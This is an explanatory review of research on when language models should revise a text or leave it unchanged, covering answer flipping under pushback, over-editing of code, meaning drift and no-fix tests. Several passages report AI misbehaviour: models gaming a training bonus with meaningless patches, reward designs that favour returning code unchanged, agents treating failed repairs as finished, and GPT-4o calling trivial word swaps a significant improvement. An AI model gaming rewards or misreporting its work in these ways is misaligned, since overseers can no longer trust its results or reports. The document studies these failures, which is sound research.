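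Without the organiser's records or any other test, the same loop can only prompt the model to identify a fault or say there is none. If the model wrongly answered "no change needed", the loop would end on the first attempt.

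## What does a forced rewrite damage?

If a model has to change a text but hasn't found a fault in it, it will probably change something that was fine. It may replace a right answer with a wrong one, alter a claim or add unnecessary code. It may also reword the text and leave any real fault in place. Several experiments test the effect on right answers by comparing forced prompts with milder ones on the same questions. The evidence on altered claims and unnecessary code comes mostly from ordinary requests to rewrite or repair, so it can't show how much extra harm a forced prompt does.

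### Right answers lost after a neutral request

Just asking a model to review its answers can lead it to replace right ones with wrong ones. The best-known evidence comes from models that are now outdated. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right.

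When asked to reconsider its answers over two rounds, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of school mathematics problems. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round and rose only to 41.8% after the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

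Earlier studies had reported gains from similar loops, but their programs stopped revising as soon as an answer was right. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% in mathematics and 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

Revision could lower accuracy even when the model wasn't told its answer was wrong. Llama 2 was told to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", yet its mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round.

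Huang and colleagues also reran one of Madaan's experiments, on writing text under set constraints. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a better initial prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it. The original gain had come from instructions that the original prompt left out.

Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic, reasoning and word games, and found an overall gain on every test. In one test, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers to 17.9% of these problems and changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

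Haiku did worse where checking was harder. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its first answers had been right, so it lost 38% of those. In Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue must point to several target words, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored higher after revising their clues.

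Some of the strongest recent models still abandon right answers this way. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models with questions about images, GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 12.8% of items when asked only for its final answer. The rates for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were indistinguishable from zero.

### Right answers lost after "that's wrong"

Telling a model that its work has a fault usually increases the losses. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten now-dated models classification questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

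Models lost more accuracy when the challenge was worded more strongly. After "Are you sure?", they changed 25% of their right answers, and accuracy fell by 8 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54%, and accuracy fell by 23 points. Accuracy fell even though models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, because they had fewer wrong answers to change and a changed answer could still be wrong.

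*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which eleven models reconsidered the same first answers to yes-or-no questions under five different instructions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones, even though yes-or-no questions should favour such instructions, because switching a wrong answer makes it right.

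Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong!" on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Each challenge followed the same first answers:

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": repaired | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "You are wrong!": repaired | "You are wrong!": spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
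| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

Across the four models, the assertion "You are wrong!" led to 16 more corrected answers than the milder question did, but also made the models abandon 62 more right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounts for most of the difference. It gave up 71% of its right answers after the assertion. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern and lost more than half of its right answers after the question. The table shows that one model's response to a challenge is a poor guide to another's. All four models are at least a generation old.

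The same model can behave very differently on other questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, while the small DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. The questions were probably much easier, since about 96% of the models' first answers to the factual ones were right.

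#### An accusation without information

The cleanest comparison of forced and unforced wording uses a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked it 200 trivia questions, of which it answered 119 correctly, and then continued each conversation in several ways:

| Second message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
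| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| A challenge that includes the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| A plausible wrong answer, with no criticism | 1 | 77 |

The bare accusation turned 60% of the right answers wrong and corrected 15% of the wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports similar fix rates of 12.5% and 14.0% for its two models after pushback, with break rates of 41.8% and 43.1%.

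The model readily adopted whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. There were 77 losses after a wrong suggestion and 15 after a correct one, though most of the 15 were errors in the automatic marking. Tran also gave four models a sentence retrieved from reference documents. When the sentence lacked the answer, the models corrected at most 16% of persistent errors and spoiled up to 70% of right answers. Outside information therefore helps only if it is relevant to the error.

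The short answers in this test may have made the damage worse. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of pushback depends on how much the model can write in reply. With full-length replies, pushback lowered estimated accuracy in only one setting, and that 1.2-point drop could have been due to chance. Still, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

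Requiring a fix can also damage correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to judge, explain and fix a program tended to assume that correct code had defects, and then made unnecessary and incorrect changes. Two prompts without the required "fix" step reduced the problem. These prompts also separated reading the requirements from checking the code, so the improvement may not be due entirely to removing that step.

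*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in six kinds of work, including programming, in which agents damaged verified work after being told it was faulty. This may be because assistants tend to accept the premise of a request. If a user asks a model to fix the bug, the model may assume there is one.

### Changed claims

A model that rewords a passage can turn a cautious claim into a firm one. Changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" adds a precision that nobody measured. GPT-5-mini changed the meaning of student essays even when told to make minimal edits.

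*Same Change, Different Meaning* tested whether other models would notice such changes. The experimenter planted one in each of 80 short passages: 40 changes to how certain or possible something was, 29 to a frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" to "all streams") and 11 to precision. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, then reworded the rest of each passage but had to keep the altered sentence exactly. Four judge models decided whether each version preserved the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved it:

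| Judge | Only the planted change | Passage also reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A broad rewrite makes an altered claim much harder to catch. Giving the judge a checklist of changes to look for, including changes in qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and cause, removed most of the false approvals. But the test included no full paraphrases known to be sound, so a judge using the checklist may also reject many good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected eight of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading.

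The experimenter planted every change, so these figures measure how often judges miss a change, not how often rewriters make one. The evidence about rewriters comes from a small side review, in which an assistant examined 24 of Gemma's rewrites without seeing the judges' verdicts and found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them. In one, Gemma had turned an inference about halos and filaments into a flat statement. In another, the original said that "much of what we 'know'" rests on other people's knowledge, while the rewrite called our perceived expertise "merely a byproduct" of other people's work.

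Gemma's prompt forced a rewrite by requiring the model to reword every sentence but one while keeping every fact and qualification. The review included no comparison with a lighter edit, so the result of 20 in 24 can't be attributed to the demand for change alone.

Small losses of wording can have large effects when the text is a set of instructions. An experiment by He began with a sound set of instructions, called a playbook, that had led to 143 right answers out of 180. When a model revised the playbook after seeing one failure, the revision fixed 28% of the wrong answers but lost 31% of the right ones, and the score fell by an average of 19 percentage points. Revising without evidence of a fault lowered it by 35. When the playbook contained a deliberately planted bad rule, revising after a failure raised the score by 5 points, but revising without evidence still lowered it by 12.

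More than half of the broken answers failed because of their format, not their content. The original playbook told the model to keep its reasoning under 150 words and to finish with a line "of the form 'Answer: <answer>'". Some revisions dropped the words "of the form", and the model then often wrote "<answer>5</answer>", which the marking program rejected. In other cases, the model reached the length limit before giving an answer. A reader would probably have thought these revisions meant the same as the original.

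### More edits than the repair needs

Over-editing is easiest to measure in code, where an experimenter can insert a fault and so knows the smallest repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. Half of the repairs needed a change to just one token. They measured the excess as

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

where *C* is the faulty code, *G* is the known repair, *M* is the model's version and *d* is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of zero means that the model changed as much as the known repair did.

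To fix a one-line boundary error in a function, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Other models that reliably passed the tests typically inserted two or more lines.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a prompt that ended with "Fix and complete my function" reduced average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and settings. It also raised the share of functions that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. Excess fell most for the models that over-edited most. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, it barely changed.

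Zhu and colleagues think the instruction leads models to try to keep the existing code rather than write a more robust program. A simpler explanation for the higher pass rate is that making fewer changes leaves fewer chances to break something.

Extra code can do harm even when a repair passes its tests. Zhu and colleagues had a model classify 530 passing repairs that contained a large amount of extra code. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program for decoding device messages that needed one check before reading a status value, but the model added six. One of them could skip reading the time field without moving past it, so the program would read part of the time as the status. The tests passed because none covered an incomplete message.

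#### Undoing the edits one at a time

In larger projects, nobody knows the smallest repair in advance. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found another way to identify needless edits:

1. They replayed an agent's work to find which step had written each part of its final patch.
2. They split the patch into blocks of changed lines that could be undone separately.
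3. They undid one block at a time and ran the task's tests again.
4. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

They applied this to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical patch changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's patch. But most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in human developers' patches under the same test. On longer tasks, the figures were 20% for models and 21% for developers.

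A block counted as "unneeded" if the tests passed without it, but tests don't cover everything. Goel and colleagues checked the unneeded blocks further and found that 89% of them changed how the program behaved. When they also counted a block as needed if it matched the behaviour of the developer's patch, the agents were 4.5 points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better. This stricter standard favours developers because it uses their patch to define what is needed.

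Removing the excess afterwards is also risky. When asked to review its own patch, an agent found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code it flagged was needed. An automatic method guided by the tests the agent could see removed 67% of the unneeded code, but 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

Instructions to preserve code may also help less on whole projects. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which prompts for minimal changes barely helped at that scale.

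All of these tasks needed a change, and the prompts were right to ask for one. The results show that models over-edit even when they aren't forced to. Demanding a bigger change would presumably make this worse, but these experiments didn't test that.

Zhong and colleagues found that rewarding smaller edits can bring back unchanged outputs. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess for a repair that passed its tests, and −0.2 for one that failed. The model made much smaller repairs, and training on the same reward left its general coding ability intact. An unchanged function fails its tests and gets −0.2, but a working repair with an excess above 0.3 gets even less. A model that could fix a function only by rewriting it would therefore get a higher reward for returning it unchanged.

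### New wording, same fault

The least visible damage from a forced rewrite is that the text looks revised but keeps its faults. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when a model's criticism of its draft is weak, the revision may rephrase an error without correcting it.

Here is the faulty sentence from the parish newsletter, before and after such a revision:

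- **Before:** "Over those four months, 212 residents returned the form, and most of them was in favour of the new bus route."
- **After:** "During those four months, 212 residents returned the form, and most of them was in support of the new bus route."

The model has replaced "Over" with "During" and "favour" with "support". Both errors remain. For the whole paragraph, including the unchanged first sentence, the edit distances are as follows:

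| Version | Character edits | Distance | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Verb corrected | 3 | 2.0% | 1 |
| Both errors corrected | 8 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Two words swapped for synonyms | 12 | 7.9% | 2 |

The useless revision changes more of the text than the complete repair does. A program that required a change of at least 6% would accept the synonyms and reject the repair.

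A minimum-distance rule favours rewording because rewording is much easier to produce. Almost every sentence contains words that a model can swap safely, whereas a repair requires finding the fault and may change only a few characters. Retrying makes this worse. Suppose a model returns the paragraph unchanged 40% of the time, repairs it fully 30% and only swaps the two words 30%. If the program retries until the change is at least 5%, half of the accepted texts are repaired. If the minimum is 6%, the program rejects every repair and accepts only the word swaps.

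A model can satisfy a rule that requires a change in every round by alternating between two wordings. When Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue.", it only switched between "begin" and "start", which changed 20% of the characters each time.

A similar problem occurs in conversation, where Alnasser and colleagues found that 33% of replies to a challenge contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those apologetic replies kept the original claim. Keeping the claim was often right, since most of the factual answers had been correct. But a user could easily mistake the apology for a correction, and a program that measures edit distance would record a new answer.

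Limiting the size of an edit has the opposite weakness, because a model can meet any limit by returning the text unchanged. In their main comparison, Zhu and colleagues avoided rewarding copies that failed the tests by measuring edit size only for repairs that passed.

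## When is returning the text unchanged the right answer?

Returning a text unchanged is right when the text already satisfies the request. When that is uncertain, leaving it unchanged can still be better, because a revision might introduce a fault instead of repairing one. The choice depends on how many of the texts are faulty, how often revision fixes a faulty text, and how often it damages a good one.

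### The break-even rule

Suppose a share *p* of a batch of texts is faulty. Revision repairs a share *f* of the faulty texts and spoils a share *b* of the sound ones. If a repair counts for as much as a spoiled text, revising the whole batch pays only when repairs outnumber losses:

*pf* > (1 − *p*)*b*

Adding *pb* to both sides and dividing by *f* + *b* gives the break-even rule:

*p* > *b* / (*f* + *b*)

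For a model that repairs half of the faulty texts and spoils a tenth of the sound ones, the break-even share is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Here is what happens to three batches of 100 texts:

| Faulty before | Repaired | Spoiled | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 30 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Before its SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 47.4% of its mathematics problems wrong on the first attempt. The second attempt corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, so *f* was 0.097 (4.6/47.4) and *b* was 0.300 (15.8/52.6). At those rates, a second attempt would have raised accuracy only if more than about 76% of the first answers had been wrong. After training, this break-even point was about 14%, and 40% of the first answers were wrong, so revising raised accuracy.

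Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost exactly as many correct answers as it lost by revising its answers to the difficult reasoning questions that Stav and colleagues used. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision breaks even when 66% of first answers are wrong, and 65% of the model's first answers were wrong.

The more often a model's first answer is right, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision lowers its accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which answer most questions correctly on the first try. If a model is right 95% of the time and revision corrects half of its errors, spoiling 2.6% of its right answers cancels the gain.

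The fix rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model stalled at 20% after one round. Calculation slips, which are easier to fix than a wrong approach, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. If the break rate is 2%, the break-even share is 3% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for DeepSeek. These models are older, and a comparison of so few can't establish a general trend.

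Applying the rule requires measuring *f* and *b*, and marking errors can distort both. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined small and mid-sized models whose answers the marking program sometimes couldn't read. A right answer in an unreadable format counts as wrong, so a revision that only restores the format counts as a fix. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the program can't read ten of those answers. If the revision only makes those ten readable, the measured fix rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, although the model hasn't corrected anything. In the paper's data, formatting differences accounted for nearly all of the swing between apparent gains and losses.

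#### Revising more than once

The rule also predicts where repeated revision ends up. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes work by Liu and Meng that puts the two rates into a Markov model, in which each round depends only on whether the text is currently right or wrong. If the rates stay the same, the faulty share after another round is:

*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)*b*

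This share stops changing when it reaches the break-even point, *b*/(*f* + *b*), which is about 17% when *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. A batch that starts 50% faulty falls toward that level, going to 30%, 22% and then 19%. A batch that starts 5% faulty gets worse, rising to 12%, 15% and then 16%.

Real loops probably stop short of that, because the edits usually shrink after the first round or two, and both rates should shrink with them. But the calculation shows why revising a good batch again can be a bad idea, even if the model fixes a far larger share of the wrong items than it spoils of the right ones.

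### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

A repair and a spoiled text are seldom worth the same. If spoiling a sound text does *k* times as much harm as a repair does good, the rule becomes:

*p* > *kb* / (*f* + *kb*)

With the same model as before (*f* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1), break-even rises from 17% to 50% when *k* = 5 and falls to 4% when *k* = 0.2.

A high *k* suits text that someone has already checked, such as a contract or a published figure, because nobody is likely to check it again for new mistakes. A low *k* suits a rough draft that an editor will read anyway, with the changes marked and easy to undo. In the parish newsletter, a wrong end date would be worse than an embarrassing wrong verb because it would mislead people.

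Checking the revisions also takes time. If the time spent on each text is worth *c* repairs, the threshold becomes (*kb* + *c*)/(*f* + *kb*). At *k* = 1, setting *c* to 0.05 raises it from 17% to 25%.

All of this assumes a choice between revising every text and revising none. A model that could tell which texts were faulty would leave the sound ones alone, so *b* would be close to zero and revision would be worthwhile for almost any batch. Measuring how well models can do this requires a test that contains both faulty and sound texts.

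### Tests with nothing to fix

The most thorough such test is for code. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before giving the agent the old bug report. The right response was an empty patch, though the agent could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. This situation is common in practice because bug reports often remain open after the bug is fixed.

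Given only the report, five models working in four agent systems made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models and ran the same prompts on the original, unfixed code:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs fixed | Sonnet 4.6: needless edits | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs fixed | GPT-5.4 mini: needless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
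| Bug report only | 72.0% | 35.0% | 60.8% | 39.5% |
| "Please edit the codebase" | 70.0% | 43.5% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 71.5% | 34.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or report that it is gone | 72.5% | 19.5% | 65.5% | 11.5% |

The last prompt greatly reduced needless edits without a measurable loss on real bugs. If a needless edit is as bad as a repair is good, GPT-5.4 mini's break-even share of open bugs falls from 48% with the "edit" prompt to 15% with the last prompt. This weighting is harsh, because many needless edits break nothing. In nearly half of Sonnet's runs with needless edits, at least one such edit did not change the program's behaviour.

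Reproducing the bug wasn't enough to prevent unnecessary edits. According to a GPT-5.4 judge that read the logs, Sonnet identified the bug as already fixed in about 80% of runs with either of the last two prompts. It left the code alone in 80.5% of runs when the prompt allowed it to, but in only 65.5% when the prompt didn't. So in some runs Sonnet identified the bug as fixed and edited the code anyway. The judge made mistakes (its precision was 80.5% and its recall 75% against human labels), but the 15-point gap in how often Sonnet left the code alone doesn't depend on the judge. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

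#### Half-finished repairs

The same prompt made results worse on a third version of the task, where the agent should have kept working. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 issues on which GPT-5 nano had written a patch that failed the tests, and left that patch in place. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the prompt also allowed them to report that the bug was gone, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

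These issues were hard, and the two models fixed only 27.3% and 24.4% of them when starting from the original code. When starting from the failed patch, they fixed just 8.7% and 5.3%, so the patch seems to have led them to treat the issues as already fixed. I find this half of the study more worrying, because a bug report closed by mistake is harder to notice than a needless edit, which at least shows up in code review.

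#### Prose and translation

*CLFEC* (2026) tests the correction of Chinese professional writing and includes a set of paragraphs with no errors, where every edit is a mistake. It counts edits per 100 characters. One method that added retrieved reference material to the prompt made many more edits with every model tested. An agent that had to list its corrections before applying them made far fewer edits.

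Models can also edit too little. *LangMark* (2025) tests the correction of machine translations, where only some segments need changes. Even the models that edited most, all of them now old, made fewer changes than human linguists. Yet only GPT-4o scored higher than the unedited translation on character overlap with the human version. Like BLEU, this kind of score can favour leaving the text unchanged.

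### Silence in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests edits while a developer types. The developer hasn't asked for these edits, so even a correct one can be an interruption. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft trained to make no suggestion when it has nothing useful to offer.

The model writes its suggestions as patches, each giving a file, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. It is prompted to output an empty string if it has no good edit, in which case the editor shows nothing.

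#### How the model learned to stay silent

Examples with no edit made up 45% of the supervised fine-tuning data and 21% of the reinforcement learning data. For comparison, 17% of the editing examples Diab used to train Reviser needed no change.

During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the reference answer:

1. If the reference was "no edit", silence earned 1 and any edit earned 0.
2. If the reference contained an edit and the model stayed silent, a judge model scored the silence. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 passed.
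3. If the model suggested an edit, a judge scored its quality, and it needed at least 0.8.

Speaking was therefore held to a higher standard than silence. The developers report that judging silence leniently in doubtful cases produced models that did better with real users, but they give no controlled comparison.

When training also included a bonus for responses with several patches, the models learned to earn it by adding meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. Versions trained with the bonus had a lower median acceptance rate in an offline test than those trained without it (30.7% against 34.4%). The two groups differed in other ways too, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap.

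#### Patches that change nothing

A no-op patch deletes a line and adds the same line back. It leaves the file unchanged, as an empty string would, but the developers treat the two very differently. If every patch in a response is a no-op, they class the response as a critical error and give it no reward. If a no-op appears alongside real edits, they class it as suboptimal and remove it from the training examples, but don't penalise it in reinforcement learning. They suggest such a patch may even help the model by letting it consider one location before moving on to a better one.

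It would be useful for other editing tools to distinguish a response that openly contains no edit, which is a valid answer, from one that is formatted as an edit but changes nothing, which is a fault.

#### What the tests found

One set of test cases, MustAvoid, consists of situations where earlier models had made unwanted suggestions. The final model avoided them in 92.0% of cases in one version of the test and 89.1% in the other. A model that never suggested anything would presumably do very well on these cases, so the developers also score the model on situations where a suggestion is needed.

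Another test replays moments when developers had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion. After fine-tuning, the first version of the new model withheld a suggestion 1.59 times as often on the rejected cases as on the accepted ones. Reinforcement learning raised this ratio to 2.23, so the model had become more selective as well as making fewer suggestions. However, the model's developers had tuned their judge on the same cases, which may make the result look better than it is.

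The online experiments randomly assigned VS Code users to the old or the new system. The clearest result is that suggestions appeared 11% sooner with the final system. Dismissed suggestions fell by 10.06%, with a margin of error of 9.85 points, but that result isn't significant after correction for the 12 measures reported.

The fall in dismissals probably came from the changes to the editor rather than the model. When the developers tested the same model without those changes, dismissals rose by 12.24%, and users kept 13.27% fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds. One change, which stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in another form, cut dismissals by 22.40% with the model held fixed.

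None of the experiments varied only how readily the model returned an empty response. Across 20 candidate models, the number of empty responses correlated weakly with the amount of code users kept, positively in the first phase of the project and negatively in the second. The right number of empty responses is therefore still unknown, and it may differ between people. The developers plan to let users set how often they want suggestions, which amounts to letting each user choose *k*.

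### Models that decide when to stop

Copilot's model decides about one edit at a time. Stroganov tested a longer process, in which models revised their own standing instructions, or system prompts, and chose when to stop. Six models completed nine runs each. Each model could do whatever it liked in three runs, had to make itself happier in another three, and had to make itself better in the remaining three.

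Each run started with an empty prompt, and most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile. The instructions always explicitly allowed stopping.

| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
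| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4% | 2.8 |

The Claude models usually stopped within three rounds. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of that run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", and described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 made smaller edits, and one of its revisions only added "health literacy" to a list.

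The assigned goal mattered, though less than the model did. Models finished 15 of 18 runs when they had no goal and 7 of 18 when the goal was to improve. An instruction to make something better seems to make some models less likely to judge it good enough.

#### Were the changes improvements?

Stroganov tested a sample of changes from the "improvement" runs by having each model blindly compare its own answers under the old and new prompts. The models judged while working under the old prompt. "Indistinguishable" means that a model's choice changed when the order of the answers changed. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

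| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of Claude's wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt, so they don't clearly show that the models that stopped early had made the useful changes. Only six comparisons covered later changes by the two Claude models, and they split evenly between better, worse and indistinguishable. Across all the models, writing a first prompt beat having none in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

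The audit also can't show that the Claude models were right to stop, because it covers only the changes that a model made. To test the decision to stop, an experimenter would have to make a model keep revising after it had declared itself finished and then check whether the extra revisions helped.

GPT-4o reversed its choice in all 20 pairs. A judge that picked at random would reverse itself about half the time, so 20 reversals would happen by chance only about once in a million. GPT-4o must therefore have been choosing by position. The two answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may be a poor judge of such pairs, and a stronger judge could have settled which. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit measures whether a model can detect a difference in its own outputs rather than whether one exists.

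GPT-5.1's losses are more informative because its judge chose consistently, usually picking the shorter and more concrete answer. However, the 800-token limit on each answer may have cut off some of the long ones.

The study as a whole has other limits. Three runs per condition is very few, all six models are now old, and Claude helped write the paper, in which the Claude models perform well. Stroganov discloses Claude's help and has released the data.

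In the 631 notes they wrote during the "improvement" runs, the models never mentioned that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance. A model that treats one slightly better answer as proof that a new prompt is better will always find a reason for another edit. Running each test question several times under both prompts, and keeping the old prompt unless the new one does clearly better, would make "no change" the default.

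### What a useful "no change" reply contains

An editor that shows nothing is easy to understand, but a chatbot that returns the same paragraph is not. The user can't tell whether the model checked the text and found it sound, missed the fault or failed to do the task. A good reply removes that doubt. There is little direct evidence on which details help readers most, but the failures in these experiments suggest four:

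- **That nothing changed.** The reply should open with this and needn't repeat the text.
- **What the model checked.** This could be the grammar, or whether the dates agree.
- **Evidence the user can verify.** For code, this could be a test result or the earlier change that fixed the bug. For prose, it could be the two phrases that the model compared.
- **What it couldn't check.** This tells the user where a fault could remain.

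For a corrected version of the newsletter paragraph, such a reply might be: "I made no changes. The grammar is correct, and 'March to May' matches 'three months'. I can't confirm the dates or the 212 forms without your records."

Evidence of the checks matters because a model can invent a list of checks as easily as a list of corrections. Requiring evidence would also help with half-finished repairs, because an agent that must include the output of a test for the reported bug can't easily close the report while that test still fails. In the runs that Gloaguen and colleagues analysed, Sonnet added a test in 69% of the cases where it correctly left the code alone and in 41% of the cases where it edited needlessly.

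A model should sometimes leave an error it has noticed in the text. If the newsletter still has both "March to May" and "four months", the model should correct the verb, leave both time spans unchanged and ask which one is wrong.

Software needs the same information in a form it can read. An empty output could mean that the text is fine, that the model ran out of time or that the connection failed, so a program should require an explicit status such as "no change needed", with the reason in a separate field. It should also compare the returned text with the input, in case the model reports no change but has made one.
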